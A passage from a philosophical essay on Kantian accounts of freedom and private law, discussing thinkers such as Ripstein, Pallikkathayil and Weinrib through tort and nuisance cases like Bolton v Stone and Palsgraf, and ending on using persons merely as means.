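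Zanitelli (2022), in *Freedom as Non-Domination and Private Law's Autonomy*, argues that Ripstein uses two ideas of freedom. *Legal* freedom is control over what belongs to you. Ripstein relies on it in disputes between private persons, for example when a man pulls down his garage and his neighbour's mushrooms die for lack of shade. *Factual* freedom is not having to depend on other people's permission for everything you do. Ripstein relies on it when he argues that the state must relieve poverty. He compares a poor person to a landless person who needs permission even to stand still, because every piece of ground has a private owner. Zanitelli concludes that Ripstein makes private law serve the goal of preventing this kind of dependence, although Ripstein set out to show that private law serves no goal outside itself.

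The landless person seems to have a better case than the beekeeper, even if we use only the idea of legal freedom. Her body is one of her means, and a body has to be somewhere. If every owner may push her off his land, other people decide where her body may be, which comes close to deciding what she may do with it. Pallikkathayil doubts that poverty makes people unfree in Ripstein's sense, because the rich still may not assault the poor, and the poor may be secure in the little they have. That is plausible for someone who owns a hut, but much less so for someone with nowhere to stand. Ripstein may therefore be able to defend a right to be somewhere without a second idea of freedom. But the beekeeper already has somewhere to be, so that right would not give her a road.

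### Freedom as unhindered movement

Ebels-Duggan proposes to define freedom without mentioning rights. On her definition, a person is externally free if she can move her body in space to pursue her ends and other people do not hinder her. She calls this conception descriptive, because we can tell whether someone is free in this sense without first settling a moral question. She calls conceptions like Ripstein's normative.

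On the descriptive definition, the beekeeper is clearly unfree, and a road would make her freer. The definition also fits how people ordinarily talk about prisons and taxes. Valentini points out that, on Ripstein's definition, a murderer who serves a just sentence has lost no freedom, because he has no right to be anywhere else. Ripstein himself does not always use "freedom" this way. He describes using force to rescue someone from a kidnapper as rightful coercion, and he says that coercion limits freedom, which implies that the kidnapper had some freedom to lose.

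Ebels-Duggan also uses the descriptive definition to defend property. Many projects require more things than a person can hold at once, and for longer than she can hold them. A carpenter who had to keep her hands on every board to stop others from taking it would never finish a table. Property prevents her from taking other people's boards, but this restricts her much less than if everyone were free to take hers.

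Pallikkathayil replies that whether people are less restricted with property than without it depends on what they want to do. Someone who wants to live as a nomad, hunting and gathering, might pursue more of his ends if nobody, himself included, owned anything. Property hinders him more than it helps him, while the opposite is true for the carpenter. To say which arrangement contains more freedom, we would have to decide which ends to protect from hindrance, and we can't do that using the idea of freedom alone.

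Hart had made a similar objection to Rawls, whose first principle of justice originally gave everyone the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Rules of order in a debate stop people from speaking whenever they please. Hart observed that these rules protect a liberty worth more to the speakers than the one they give up, but do not increase the total amount of liberty. Rawls responded by asking instead which liberties people need to develop a sense of justice and a conception of what is worth pursuing in life.

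Pallikkathayil thinks Kantians cannot borrow Rawls's answer. Rawls asked how people who already cooperate should share the benefits and burdens, and it makes sense to assume that they need these two capacities. Kantians ask the earlier question of why anyone may force people to cooperate at all. They might want to give priority to ends that help people develop as agents, but they hold that nobody may enforce duties of virtue, and the duty to help others develop may be one of them.

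Valentini is willing to bring in other principles openly. She suggests that people have a right to a certain amount of freedom, and that the theory should explain separately what freedom is and how much of it each person should have. The theory would also need a measure of freedom, either one that only counts a person's options or one that also considers how important they are. This avoids the circle, but it makes freedom only one of several things on which rights depend. It also does not yet tell us who wrongs whom, because the shopper and the taker both leave the neighbour without pancakes, and a measure of her remaining options will not show which of them she can complain about.

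### Love's dilemma

Love argues that such difficulties affect all theories that define freedom as non-interference. Supporters of these theories want a definition that contains no moral ideas, fits our intuitions about who is free, and can serve as a foundation for moral theory. Love presents them with a dilemma. If they count only some hindrances as making a person unfree, such as those that violate her rights or those for which others are morally responsible, the definition may fit our intuitions, but it then relies on moral judgments that the theory was supposed to explain.

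If they count every hindrance instead, they avoid this circularity, but the definition no longer captures what people care about. A patient who accepts the only promising treatment for her illness makes an important free choice, although she has very few options. A slave might have more options than he would if released, and someone who merely counts options would have to call him freer as a slave. Ian Carter, who defends a non-interference view, accepts that slavery and unfreedom are only contingently connected. Love thinks this conflicts with a basic intuition about what it is to be unfree.

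The first half of the dilemma resembles Valentini's objection to Ripstein, so Love has to explain why it doesn't apply to Kantians too. Love answers that Kantian freedom is moral but not "moralized". A moralized definition starts from non-interference and then narrows it with a separate account of rights. Kantians start from the claim that each person has the right to direct her own will in the world and nobody else's. This claim does not presuppose a list of rights. Since Love treats being free and having one's rights respected as the same thing, we need not settle either first.

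This is a good reply to the charge that the definition is circular. It also helps with the case of the imprisoned murderer, because Love presents Kantian freedom as one conception of freedom among several. We can say that the murderer is unfree in the sense that he cannot leave his cell, while denying that anyone has violated the freedom he has a right to.

The starting claim, that each person directs her own will, is probably enough to generate a right against assault, because someone who ties a man to a chair is plainly directing more than his own will. But nobody can tell from it who owns a carton of milk. Love accepts this, arguing that right concerns relations between persons who can choose, so people have no innate rights to particular external objects and must settle such rights together. Ripstein, who also accepts some indeterminacy, replies that his theory appears circular only because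 his critics misunderstand what a Kantian right is. Valentini is therefore right that freedom as independence does not determine all our rights, but it may still determine some of them and who is entitled to settle the rest.

### The body and the cliff edge

Pallikkathayil also keeps a moral definition, but gives a different argument for the first set of rights. On this view, external freedom consists in having effective rights against others. Pallikkathayil argues that without rights over our bodies, the idea of external freedom would not apply to us at all. We cannot defend these rights by saying that they make us freer, because that would require a way of measuring freedom that does not depend on rights.

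If a labourer were available for a farmer's use, like a ladder, everything the labourer had would be at the farmer's disposal too. The labourer could not own a coat in any sense that the farmer had to respect. He must therefore belong to himself before anything else can belong to him. Since he has a body, this means that he must have rights over it.

This argument establishes that everyone must have some bodily rights, but not exactly which ones. Ripstein gives the example of a person who shouts loudly enough to startle someone standing at the edge of a cliff, without touching him. He says that whether the shout wrongs the man depends on what each of them has a right to, not on how much air it pushed towards him. Pallikkathayil adds that we cannot answer such questions precisely by reasoning alone. People who accept that everyone has a right to her body can still reasonably disagree about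 how loud a shout must be, or how dangerous the place, before it is a wrong.

If the shouter decides the matter for both of them, he has a power over the man at the cliff edge that the man does not have over him. Kant's innate right includes equality, which means that others may not bind a person to more than she can in turn bind them to. Pallikkathayil infers that everyone must share the right to settle the limits of bodily rights, and that people can share it only through a common decision procedure. Similar problems arise over who judges particular disputes and who assures people that others will respect their rights. A state can solve all three problems through its legislature, courts and executive. Kant had argued for the state from the need to secure property, but this argument requires no assumption about property.

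If citizens decide where the limits lie, Ebels-Duggan's question about the state returns, since citizens might seem free to put the limits anywhere. Ripstein answers that officials must act for public purposes and on terms to which citizens could consent. This excludes slavery but does not require democracy. Pallikkathayil argues that someone who starts making laws for other people claims a right they do not have, so the final authority to make law must actually belong to the citizens, even if they elect representatives to use it. Citizens need freedom of speech, conscience and association to exercise this shared authority properly. They also need food, water and shelter, and perhaps some education. A scheme of rights that left them without these things would be inconsistent with their position as lawmakers.

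The beekeeper can now demand a road, because citizens have to be able to discuss the laws, learn how they are working, and reach shops and schools. Pallikkathayil thinks the state may also have to fund a postal service or public internet connections. The beekeeper's complaint is therefore against the state, and until the law gives her a right to cross, the farmers do not wrong her by refusing passage. But suppose she has a fast internet connection and a grocer who delivers by drone. She could then take part in public life without leaving her acre, but most people would still think she should be able to leave it.

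Kantians also disagree about how far bodily rights depend on law. Love treats basic bodily rights as following from the right to freedom and simple facts about having bodies, though working out their precise content may be difficult. Hasan (2023), in *The Body in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, considers a challenge from Pallikkathayil's earlier work. Bodily rights seem far more central to independence than property rights do, but they raise many of the same problems about boundaries, disputes and enforcement, so perhaps Kant should have treated our bodies as political constructions too.

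Others question whether people have any definite rights before law exists. According to Davies, in *Kant's Innate Right and Bodily Rights*, Flikschuh denies that the innate right provides concrete entitlements, against a trend that includes Ripstein and Pallikkathayil. Hanisch (2018), in *The Mirage of Kantian Human Rights*, argues that Kant always starts from within a legal order, and that the rights people have in a "state of nature", a condition without public law, are only what remains when we imagine legal institutions away.

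Suppose two castaways meet on an island that no state governs, and one beats the other to make him fetch water. If there were no wrongs without law, the beaten man would have been harmed but not wronged. He would also find it hard to explain why his attacker ought to make laws with him instead of continuing to beat him. Pallikkathayil's argument for democracy depends on each man having some standing before there is any law, and that premise seems right.

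*Democratic Law in the State of Nature* (2026), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, objects to basing this standing on each person's innate right. It accepts that even the most basic rights must be determined collectively, but doubts that a right each person holds as an individual can produce genuinely democratic law. Pallikkathayil could reply that the innate right is not individual in that way, since it includes equality with everyone else from the start.

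### Wrongs before law and wrongs through law

If bodily rights have at least a core that does not depend on law, some effects wrong people whether or not a law forbids them. Killing, beating, drugging and enslaving someone wrong her in this way because they destroy or take over what she acts with. The argument that people must have some bodily rights to have any rights does not quite establish this. A society that let everyone slap everyone else once a day would still give people equal bodily rights. To say that the slaps are wrongs, we also need the claim that nobody has authority over another person's will and the fact that a person's body is what she acts with.

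Kant's theory extends this protection to things a person is physically holding. If a traveller picks an apple in a place without laws, another traveller may not pull it out of her hand, because he would have to act on her body. But if she puts it down, taking it would not violate her right over her body. She may say that the apple is hers, but she alone would be deciding that everyone else must leave it where it is. Kantians therefore hold that rights to things are provisional until there is a public authority to settle them.

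As with the apple on the ground, taking the milk from the fridge is a full violation of the neighbour's rights only under a system of property that makes the milk hers while she is in another room. The same is true of the stranger's nap in someone else's bed. Valentini is therefore right about many of Ripstein's examples. People who already accept ordinary property law find them persuasive, but we could not derive the same verdicts from freedom alone.

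Other effects become wrongs when the law settles a question that had more than one acceptable answer. Love's example is which side of the road people drive on. The seedlings could be another. If a legislature gave growers a right to the shelter provided by fences that had stood for twenty years, a neighbour who took down such a fence would wrong the grower, even though removing it before the law passed would have caused the same wind damage to the seedlings without wronging her.

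Shouting at a cliff edge could wrong someone independently of any law, or only because it crosses a limit that people have set. Someone who creeps up behind a man leaning over the drop and shouts in his ear seems to wrong him even if no legislature has considered the matter. But if someone calls a dog from twenty metres away and startles the man, whether he can complain depends on a limit that people could reasonably have set in several places. Until they set one, there may be no answer.

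Kantians disagree about what lawmakers may consider when they set the limit. Zanitelli reads Ripstein as holding that they must ask only how to reconcile the freedom of the person who acts with the freedom of those he might injure, not how to compensate victims or increase society's wealth. Pallikkathayil lets them consider whether a rule is easy to misapply or abuse and whether it makes the state more stable, but not how to maximize welfare. Love allows citizens to balance their interests against one another, as long as the result is compatible with everyone's innate rights. Love's view seems the most realistic for the cliff path, since it is hard to choose between ten metres and fifty without asking how many people might fall and how much the others mind keeping quiet.

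All of these accounts limit what lawmakers can decide. Lawmakers could not give employers a right to beat their workers, because workers can claim a part in making the law only if they are not at anyone else's disposal. Lawmakers also could not make disappointing someone a wrong, because then if two people wanted the last carton of milk, neither could buy it without wronging the other.

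## Carelessness, nuisance and lost business

Most people who injure others do not mean to, like someone who calls a dog near a cliff and startles somebody. Such injuries fall mainly under tort law, which deals with wrongs between private persons other than breaches of contract. The main Kantian accounts of tort law are *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) by the Canadian legal theorist Ernest Weinrib and Ripstein's *Private Wrongs*. Both treat a tort as one person's violation of another's right and reject the view that judges should decide tort cases by asking which result would be best for society.

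In *Retrieving the Idea of a Private Wrong*, the opening chapter of *Private Wrongs*, Ripstein describes a person who sues as complaining that the defendant may not do this to her, not merely that he broke a rule or that something terrible has happened to her. Suppose several drivers pass a crossing while texting and one of them hits a pedestrian. Only that driver owes the pedestrian anything, although the others were just as careless.

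### Risks that everyone imposes

The texting driver damages the pedestrian's body but does not use it for a purpose of his own. On Ripstein's account, using and damaging are the two ways of violating her right to control her means. But not every accident can be a wrong, because people who use their bodies, cars and houses near one another will inevitably cause some damage. If all damage were a wrong, nobody could drive or dig a ditch without the consent of everyone nearby. Some unintended damage must still be a wrong, or people would have the use of their bodies only while others happened to be paying attention.

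Kantians hold that a side effect wrongs someone if it damages or impairs her means and also exceeds what everyone could impose on everyone else. A parent who drives carefully to school imposes a small risk on her neighbours, and they impose a similar risk on her when they drive to work. A neighbour who texts at the wheel imposes a risk that he could not allow everyone to impose, because then nobody could use the road safely.

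Voyiakis (2018), in *Means, rights, and opportunities*, illustrates Ripstein's account with three people. One steals a woman's camera, one wanders into the frame as she takes a picture, and one drops a banana peel on which she slips. The thief takes over her means, while the man who spoils the picture changes only her circumstances. Ripstein says that the litterer makes her means less secure by subjecting them to a risk of his choosing. She can still stop or step aside, so the litterer does not take charge of her legs in any ordinary sense. Voyiakis accepts Ripstein's verdict but points out that the litterer is "in charge" of her means in a much weaker sense than the thief is.

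The account also explains why courts reduce a careless victim's damages. The woman may demand that others keep banana peels off the pavement, but not that they protect her from her own failure to look down, because their duties would then grow with her carelessness.

In 1947 a visiting batsman at a cricket ground in Manchester hit a ball over the fence, and it struck Bessie Stone, who was standing in the road outside her house about a hundred yards away. The ground sloped, so the top of the fence was some seventeen feet above the pitch. Witnesses remembered balls reaching the road about six times in roughly thirty years, and none had hurt anybody. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the club had not been negligent. The judges agreed that the club could foresee such an accident but thought the chance so small that a reasonable club could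 go on playing.

The ball did damage Stone's means, but on the Kantian account she lost because the club had exposed her to no more risk than people ordinarily impose on one another, for instance by driving past her gate. Lord Reid, one of the judges, added that the difficulty of preventing the accident should not count. In his view, a club that cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk should not play there at all.

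Weinrib calls this the English rule and contrasts it with a formula the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under Hand's formula, a person who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss it would cause (B < P × L). Suppose a net would cost a club £600 a year and prevent a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of a £50,000 injury. The expected loss is £500 a year, so the club may do without the net. Weinrib objects that the club then saves £600 at the expense of the people in the road, and that this treats the world as a "dumping ground for one's harmful effects".

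In *Justification in Private Law*, a review of Weinrib's book, Simons (1996) gives the counterexample of Christine, who obeys every traffic rule and still has an accident. Even careful driving is risky, and she could have removed the risk only by not driving. If the burden of a precaution never counts, she seems to be negligent. Weinrib could answer that her risk was not substantial enough, but a threshold high enough to excuse Christine might also excuse a man who shuts his eyes for ten seconds on an apparently deserted road at night to win a bet. The obvious criticism of him is that keeping his eyes open would have been so easy, and that criticism depends on counting the burden of the precaution.

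Weinrib allows the cost of precautions to count when the risk is small and the cost is considerable. Simons asks why cost should matter below a threshold of risk but not above it. English practice does not clearly support Weinrib either. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing* lists ignoring the difficulty of precautions as only one of the approaches that could plausibly be called the prevailing English one.

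A better Kantian answer is that no fixed probability separates Christine from the man with the bet. Nearly everyone needs to travel, so people can all accept the risks of careful driving from one another. Nobody needs others to drive with their eyes shut. This gives the right verdicts, but partly by considering what driving is good for.

### The duty to Mrs Palsgraf

In 1924 Helen Palsgraf was standing on a railway platform in Brooklyn. Two guards helping a man onto a moving train dislodged a parcel from his arms. It was wrapped in newspaper, and nobody could have told that it contained fireworks. The fireworks exploded, and some scales farther down the platform fell on her. A jury awarded her damages, but in 1928 New York's highest court reversed the decision by four votes to three.

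The legal scholar Tim Kaye describes *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* as the canonical case in American negligence law. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that negligence is "a term of relation", and held that even if the guards had been careless with the parcel, they had breached no duty to Palsgraf, because nothing about the scene suggested a danger to someone standing where she was.

Kantians welcome this reasoning. The man with the parcel could complain that the guards had treated his property carelessly, but Palsgraf could not base her own complaint on their carelessness toward him, even though she was injured. Weinrib (2001) argues in *The Passing of Palsgraf?* that lawyers need a structured way of asking who owed a duty to whom, and criticizes a proposed official summary of American tort law for providing this less well than its predecessor.

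The dissenting judges thought that everyone owes everyone else a duty not to act with unreasonable carelessness. *Palsgraf Revisited* points out that thirteen judges considered the case in all, and that seven would have let the jury decide it. Whether Palsgraf was wronged depends partly on how we describe the risk. Pushing a man with a parcel onto a moving train can be described as a risk to the parcel, or as a scuffle beside a moving train, which endangers anyone on the platform. Cardozo's principle does not determine which description to use, but it does require Palsgraf to rely on one that includes her.

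### Noise, sunlight and being looked at

The law of private nuisance protects the use and enjoyment of land, mostly against things like smoke, smells and noise. Unlike the cricket ball, these are often continuous and certain. They are also typical side effects, since the neighbour who burns rubbish isn't trying to send smoke next door. *Nuisance as a Strict Liability Wrong* describes nuisances as the regrettable side effects of productive uses of land.

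The classic statement of what neighbours must put up with comes from *Bamford v Turnley* (1862), in which a man burned bricks on his land and made his neighbour's house unpleasant to live in. The neighbour won. Baron Bramwell, one of the judges, said that people must tolerate the effects of ordinary activities, such as burning weeds or making noise during repairs, under a rule of "give and take, live and let live". Each neighbour suffers from the others' repairs and can make repairs in turn. The rule did not cover brick kilns because most people did not have one.

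In the 1950s, the Fontainebleau Hotel in Miami Beach started building a fourteen-storey extension that would shade the pool and sunbathing areas of the neighbouring Eden Roc hotel on winter afternoons. The Eden Roc's owner accused the Fontainebleau of acting partly from ill will. A trial judge halted the work, but in *Fontainebleau Hotel Corp. v. Forty-Five Twenty-Five, Inc.* (1959), a Florida appeal court let it continue because landowners had no legal right to light that reached their land across someone else's.

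Ripstein observes in *Retrieving the Idea of a Private Wrong* that a person can get a remedy when a neighbour's glass roof reflects sunlight at her, but the owner of a hotel whose beach lies in shadow cannot. The Kantian account offers an explanation for this difference, which looks arbitrary because too little sun can ruin a hotel while too much may only make someone squint. On that account, the glass roof directs light onto the neighbour's land, whereas the tower only stops light from arriving through space that its owner was free to build in. If the Eden Roc had a right to that light, it could decide how high its neighbour built by choosing where to put a swimming pool.

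A legislature could still give landowners some right to light, and English law does so for windows that have had it for twenty years. The distinction between directing something onto land and keeping something off it also does not cover everything that people experience as a nuisance. In *Fearn v Tate Gallery* (2023), owners of glass-walled flats in London complained that visitors to a museum's viewing platform stared in at them and took photographs. The visitors were using their own eyes, like the man who drew a stranger in the park, but the UK Supreme Court found a nuisance by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that running a public viewing platform is not an ordinary use of land, so the museum was demanding more tolerance from its neighbours than they demanded from it.

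The majority's reasoning is close to the idea that a person may impose on others only what everyone could impose on everyone. But it is hard to say what the visitors damaged. A Kantian can say that constant staring impaired the owners' use of their living rooms, but the Eden Roc's owner could reply that a shadow also impairs the use of a pool.

### Customers and furnaces

In 1410 two schoolmasters in Gloucester sued a third, who had opened a school in the same town. The two had been charging forty pence a quarter for each child and could now get only twelve. Nobody doubted their loss, but the court held that they had no claim. A Kantian would explain that the money belonged to the parents, who were free to spend it on a cheaper teacher. A right to keep their pupils would have given the two masters a right over how the parents used their own money. The loss could not wrong the masters however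 large it was, so there was no need to ask whether it exceeded what everyone could impose on everyone.

The point is harder to accept when carelessness causes the loss. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors cut a cable belonging to the local electricity board while digging up a road, and a factory that made steel alloys lost power for fourteen and a half hours. Its staff had to pour off the metal in the furnace before it solidified, which reduced the metal's value by £368. The factory also lost a profit of £400 on that batch and £1,767 on four more that it could have melted during the power cut. The English Court of Appeal awarded the factory the £368 and the £400, but not the £1,767.

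Lord Denning, one of the judges, argued openly from policy that power cuts are common, businesses can buy generators, and claims for lost production might have no end. Ripstein thinks judges need not reason this way. The contractors' carelessness damaged the batch in the furnace, which belonged to the factory, but the four later batches did not yet exist. The contractors had also made the furnace useless for the night, but Ripstein, as quoted by Voyiakis, holds that a person's means can be useless for a purpose and still "remain subject to your choice". *The Failure of Universal Theories of Tort Law* quotes Robert Stevens, a non-Kantian theorist of tort law, making the same general point that tort law is about infringing rights, not causing loss.

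The dissenting judge saw no sense in distinguishing between losses that the same careless act had caused equally directly and foreseeably. A Kantian can reply that the difference lies in what the factory had a right to. But the £368 is harder to explain than it seems, because the metal spoiled when the heat stopped, much as the seedlings died when the fence came down, and Ripstein does not count the loss of the seedlings as a wrong. The likely answer is that the fence belonged to the neighbour, so a right to have it stay up would have put the grower in charge of the neighbour's property. The cable did not belong to the contractors, so the factory could demand that they dig carefully without taking charge of anything they owned.

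### Spite

In the 1890s Edward Pickles owned land above the springs that supplied water to the city of Bradford. Water seeped underground through his land, in no definite channel, and Pickles began work that would drain it away. He said he wanted to quarry stone. The city replied that he only wanted to injure its supply so that it would have to buy him out. Lawyers remember the dispute as a case about spite, although greed seems the likelier motive. In *Bradford v Pickles* (1895), the House of Lords held that he could drain the water for either reason.

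On the Kantian explanation, the city had no right to the water before it reached the springs. Pickles therefore took nothing that belonged to the city by draining his land, whether he did it to extract stone or because he disliked the council. *Private Right and Public Right* explains that, on such a view, what one private person owes another does not depend on benefits to the public, one party's need or wealth, or subjective fault as such. The city's need for water is therefore as irrelevant as Pickles's motives. This fits Kant's claim that right concerns outward conduct, and we can still think that Pickles behaved badly.

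Many people find this very hard to accept. If someone gains nothing from a use of his land except the pleasure of hurting others, it is hard to see what worthwhile freedom a court would protect by allowing it. Germany's civil code forbids exercising a right when the only possible purpose is to harm someone else. Even the Florida court in the *Fontainebleau* case took care to say that the new building served a useful purpose and that its owner had acted only partly from spite. In *Tuttle v. Buck* (1909), a Minnesota barber alleged that a rich banker had opened a rival barbershop solely to ruin him, and the state's supreme court let the claim proceed.

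Suppose two new barbers come to town, one because he hates the established barber and the other because he needs the money. They offer the same haircuts at the same prices, and each takes twenty of the established barber's customers. If *Tuttle* is right, the established barber may have a claim against the first but not the second, even though the customers decided where to go in both cases. A Kantian will say that he had no more right to the customers in one case than in the other, and that someone else's feelings cannot create a right.

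Motive seems to matter in nuisance. In *Christie v Davey* (1893), a man banged trays and whistled to annoy the music teacher next door, and an English court ordered him to stop. Kantians can accept this result. The noise already affected the teacher's use of her house, so the question was whether it exceeded what neighbours could all impose on one another. They can all put up with one another's piano lessons, but not with noise that anyone makes purely to annoy. Pickles's motive could not have mattered in this way, because he did not affect anything that belonged to the city and so had no such effect to justify.

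Gardner gives a reason to doubt that an owner's freedom should protect him here. An owner's authority gives him options but restricts what everyone else may do with the thing, so freedom counts both for and against that authority. Gardner sees no reason to think that the owner's freedom will generally outweigh everyone else's. He justifies owners' authority by the good it does, so he suggests taking some decisions away from them when too much is at stake. On that approach, a legislature could easily forbid draining land out of spite. A Kantian would object that people's rights would then depend on how well they used them. The objection is serious, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that Pickles wronged the people of Bradford.

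### Vulnerability and safety

Gardner also questions whether authority over one's means can explain why people owe one another care. In *Holding On*, he distinguishes two sources of duties. Friends and spouses have some duties because their relationship is valuable. Strangers can owe duties simply because one is vulnerable to what the other does, as a cyclist is vulnerable to a motorist. Gardner thinks the modern duty of care is mostly of the second kind. The main precedent is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman said she had found a snail in her bottle of ginger beer. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer owed her a duty of care, though she had bought nothing from him.

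If vulnerability grounds the duty, no kind of reason belongs only to private law. Courts may have to consider many reasons, including how a rule would affect people who are not in court. Gardner compares allocating legal remedies to placing zebra crossings and speed humps, which distributes safety and convenience among road users.

Ripstein replied that there is value in "the other person's careful comportment in situations of vulnerability", though not in vulnerability itself. His example was a kidnapper, who must feed and educate the child he has taken even though their relationship has no value. Gardner answers that it may be good to do one's duty, but that this cannot explain why one has the duty. Ripstein also said that the law draws its lines according to what people have against each other. Gardner thinks this merely redescribes the rules of private law, which are what we wanted to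 explain.

The charge of redescription is only partly fair. Ripstein starts from the claim that nobody is in charge of anybody else, which is not a rule of tort law, and vulnerability alone would create too many duties. The Gloucester schoolmasters were vulnerable to a cheaper rival, and the steel factory's production was as vulnerable as its metal. A theory that starts from vulnerability must still explain why only some vulnerabilities create duties, and one way to do so is to distinguish a person's means from her circumstances. Gardner has a stronger case about how much care people owe, because the claim that nobody is in charge of anybody else does not determine how high the cricket club should build its fence.

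Gregory Keating, a tort theorist who shares the Kantian view that persons matter in themselves, thinks that carelessness wrongs people mainly because of their interest in safety. In *Reasonableness and Risk* (2025), he argues that people have fragile bodies and cannot be in charge of their lives if others are free to injure them. So we cannot work out what being in charge of oneself requires without considering people's interests. Keating accepts that some wrongs have a different basis. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a surgeon who had permission to operate on a patient's right ear found that the left was worse and operated on that instead. He acted reasonably and meant well, but he wronged the patient because she had not agreed to that operation.

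Keating's main evidence comes from strict liability, under which people must pay even for harm that they took every reasonable care to avoid. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), a cement plant covered its neighbours' land in dust although it had installed the best available equipment. New York's highest court made the company pay but did not close the plant. Keating (2007), in *Personal Inviolability and "Private Law"*, objects that Ripstein must treat such companies as at fault, and must therefore condemn useful activities that people conduct blamelessly. In Keating's view, the company would have acted wrongly only if it had failed to pay. Simons makes a similar complaint about Weinrib, using the example of a woman whose pet boar escapes despite extraordinary precautions and mauls a neighbour.

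A Kantian can say that the cement company wronged its neighbours even if it wasn't careless. Despite the company's efforts to reduce the dust, it damaged their land and was more than everyone could impose on everyone. Kantians find it harder to explain why the plant stayed open. The neighbours' losses came to about $185,000, while the plant had cost more than $45 million and employed over three hundred people, so the court thought closing it would be absurd. But if the neighbours had authority over their land, the company should have had to get their agreement, at whatever price they chose.

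Voyiakis raises another problem with the case of a diligent factory worker who loses concentration once in many years, presses the wrong button and injures a colleague. On Ripstein's account, the worker has wronged the colleague and the employer has wronged no one, so the worker should pay. Courts usually make the employer pay. Voyiakis thinks they are right, because the employer wants people to take jobs in which a moment's lapse can cause terrible injuries, and because it can spread the cost among customers. *Private Wrongs* leaves this kind of liability aside. Such cases support the argument in *The Search for a Grand Unified Theory of Tort Law* that Ripstein's single idea is too simple to explain tort law as a whole. They are weaker evidence against his account of who wrongs whom, since Voyiakis agrees that the worker is the wrongdoer.

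An interest in safety does not mark the limits of tort law very well either. Gardner objects to Keating that a landowner can sue someone for taking a short cut across a strip of ground she never uses. The ruin of a business may also hurt a person far more than a broken wrist. Keating can explain that the wrist matters because people need working bodies to direct their own lives, but this is close to Ripstein's view.

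### Setting the level

Keating also argues against the idea that people may impose on others whatever everyone could impose on everyone. If all drivers obey the speed limit, they impose equal risks on one another whether the limit is 55 miles an hour or 100. Equality requires that the limit be the same for everyone, but to choose a limit we have to ask how much people care about getting home quickly and how much they care about getting home alive.

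The same gap appears in two nineteenth-century cases. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords made the mill owner pay although he had not been careless. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a boiler exploded and landed on the property next door, and a New York court required proof of negligence. *The Domain of Torts* opens with a passage from that decision, which reasoned that "we must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads". The court also reasoned that the victim was free to run similar risks himself. Keating points out that both courts restored equality between the parties, the English judges by discouraging the risk and the American judges by letting everyone take it.

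Ripstein once held, in *Equality, Responsibility and the Law* (1998), that reasonable care balances everyone's interest in liberty against everyone's interest in security. In *The Mysterious Case of the Reasonable Person* (2001), Gardner objected that Ripstein never says what these interests include. Security might mean only that nobody disrupts one's life, or it might cover everything bad that can happen to a person. Gardner also doubted that people have any interest in being free to treat others carelessly. In *Private Wrongs*, Ripstein writes instead about how people can use their means consistently, which avoids these questions only if consistency alone can determine how fast people may drive.

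It cannot, but Kantians have a good reply. Someone has to set a common level of risk, and lawmakers may consider people's interests when they set it, as Love allows them to when they place streetlamps. A court then asks only whether the defendant kept to that level, not whether the club's enjoyment of cricket was worth more than Bessie Stone's injury. Weinrib, in *Private Law and Public Right*, requires public institutions to secure everyone's rights for reasons that all can know and acknowledge. This rules out separate speed limits for the rich and the poor, but it does not tell lawmakers whether to set the limit at 55 or 100.

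Ambulances are a harder case because they may impose risks that other drivers may not. Keating explains this by the special importance of their journeys. Kantians can say that everyone could allow everyone to speed when taking a dying patient to hospital. But they must then let the purpose of the journey affect how much risk a driver may impose, although Kant held that right does not depend on what each party is trying to achieve. So interests matter after all, both in setting the general level of permitted risk and in deciding on exceptions to it, but only for effects on things that people have a right to. However lawmakers weigh speed against safety, they need not weigh the Gloucester schoolmasters' lost fees against the town's gain from cheaper lessons, because the masters never had a right to the fees.

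## Using a person versus harming them as a side effect

A kidnapper needs his victim to get a ransom, but the cricket club whose ball hit Bessie Stone gained nothing from her being there. Many Kantians think this difference matters in itself, however badly each victim fares. They trace it to the Formula of Humanity, which forbids using a person merely as a means. If they are right, we can tell some wrongs from side effects by asking whether the agent used the person or only harmed her while pursuing something else.

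Kant says little about what counts as using someone merely as a means. His main example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly" consent to what the borrower is doing, and so does not share the end of the action (4:429–30). Philosophers have built several rival accounts on these remarks and tested them mostly on trolley problems.

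### Bystander and Footbridge

In 1967 the philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer it away from five workmen only by sending it down a side track, where it will kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed several variants. In *Bystander*, a bystander can pull a switch to turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. In *Footbridge*, someone on a bridge can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man in front of it, since she is too light to stop it herself. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Most people nevertheless think that the bystander may pull the switch but that the person on the bridge may not push the man.

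An obvious Kantian explanation is that the person on the bridge uses the heavy man to stop the trolley, whereas the bystander does not use the workman on the side track. Thomson considered and rejected this explanation in 1985. Whether it can work depends on what counts as using someone, and on what "merely" adds in the phrase "merely as a means".

### Deception, coercion and possible consent

Onora O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, holds that we use people merely as means when we draw them into a plan that they could not agree to even in principle. When a borrower deceives a lender, the lender cannot agree to his part in the borrower's plan because he does not know what it is. O'Neill thinks that coercion rules out agreement too, and that a sale can be coercive when one side is desperate, as people often are in a famine.

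In *The Right to Lie*, Christine Korsgaard (1986) argues that the test for using someone merely as a means is whether her consent is impossible, not just unlikely. A lender who sees through a false promise to repay, and is happy for the borrower to keep the money, still cannot accept the promise. If she tells him to forget about repayment, she is making him a gift, and if she says nothing, she is only pretending to accept his promise. Korsgaard concludes that a person can consent to something only if she knows what is going on and has some power over it. Actions that depend on her ignorance or powerlessness therefore use her merely as a means. On this view, a liar treats another person's reason like a machine and tries to work out which lever to pull.

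This gives a clearer verdict on the dealer who kept quiet about the piano's value than Ripstein's distinction does. His plan depends on the owner's ignorance as much as if he had lied to her, although many people think buyers are allowed to keep quiet.

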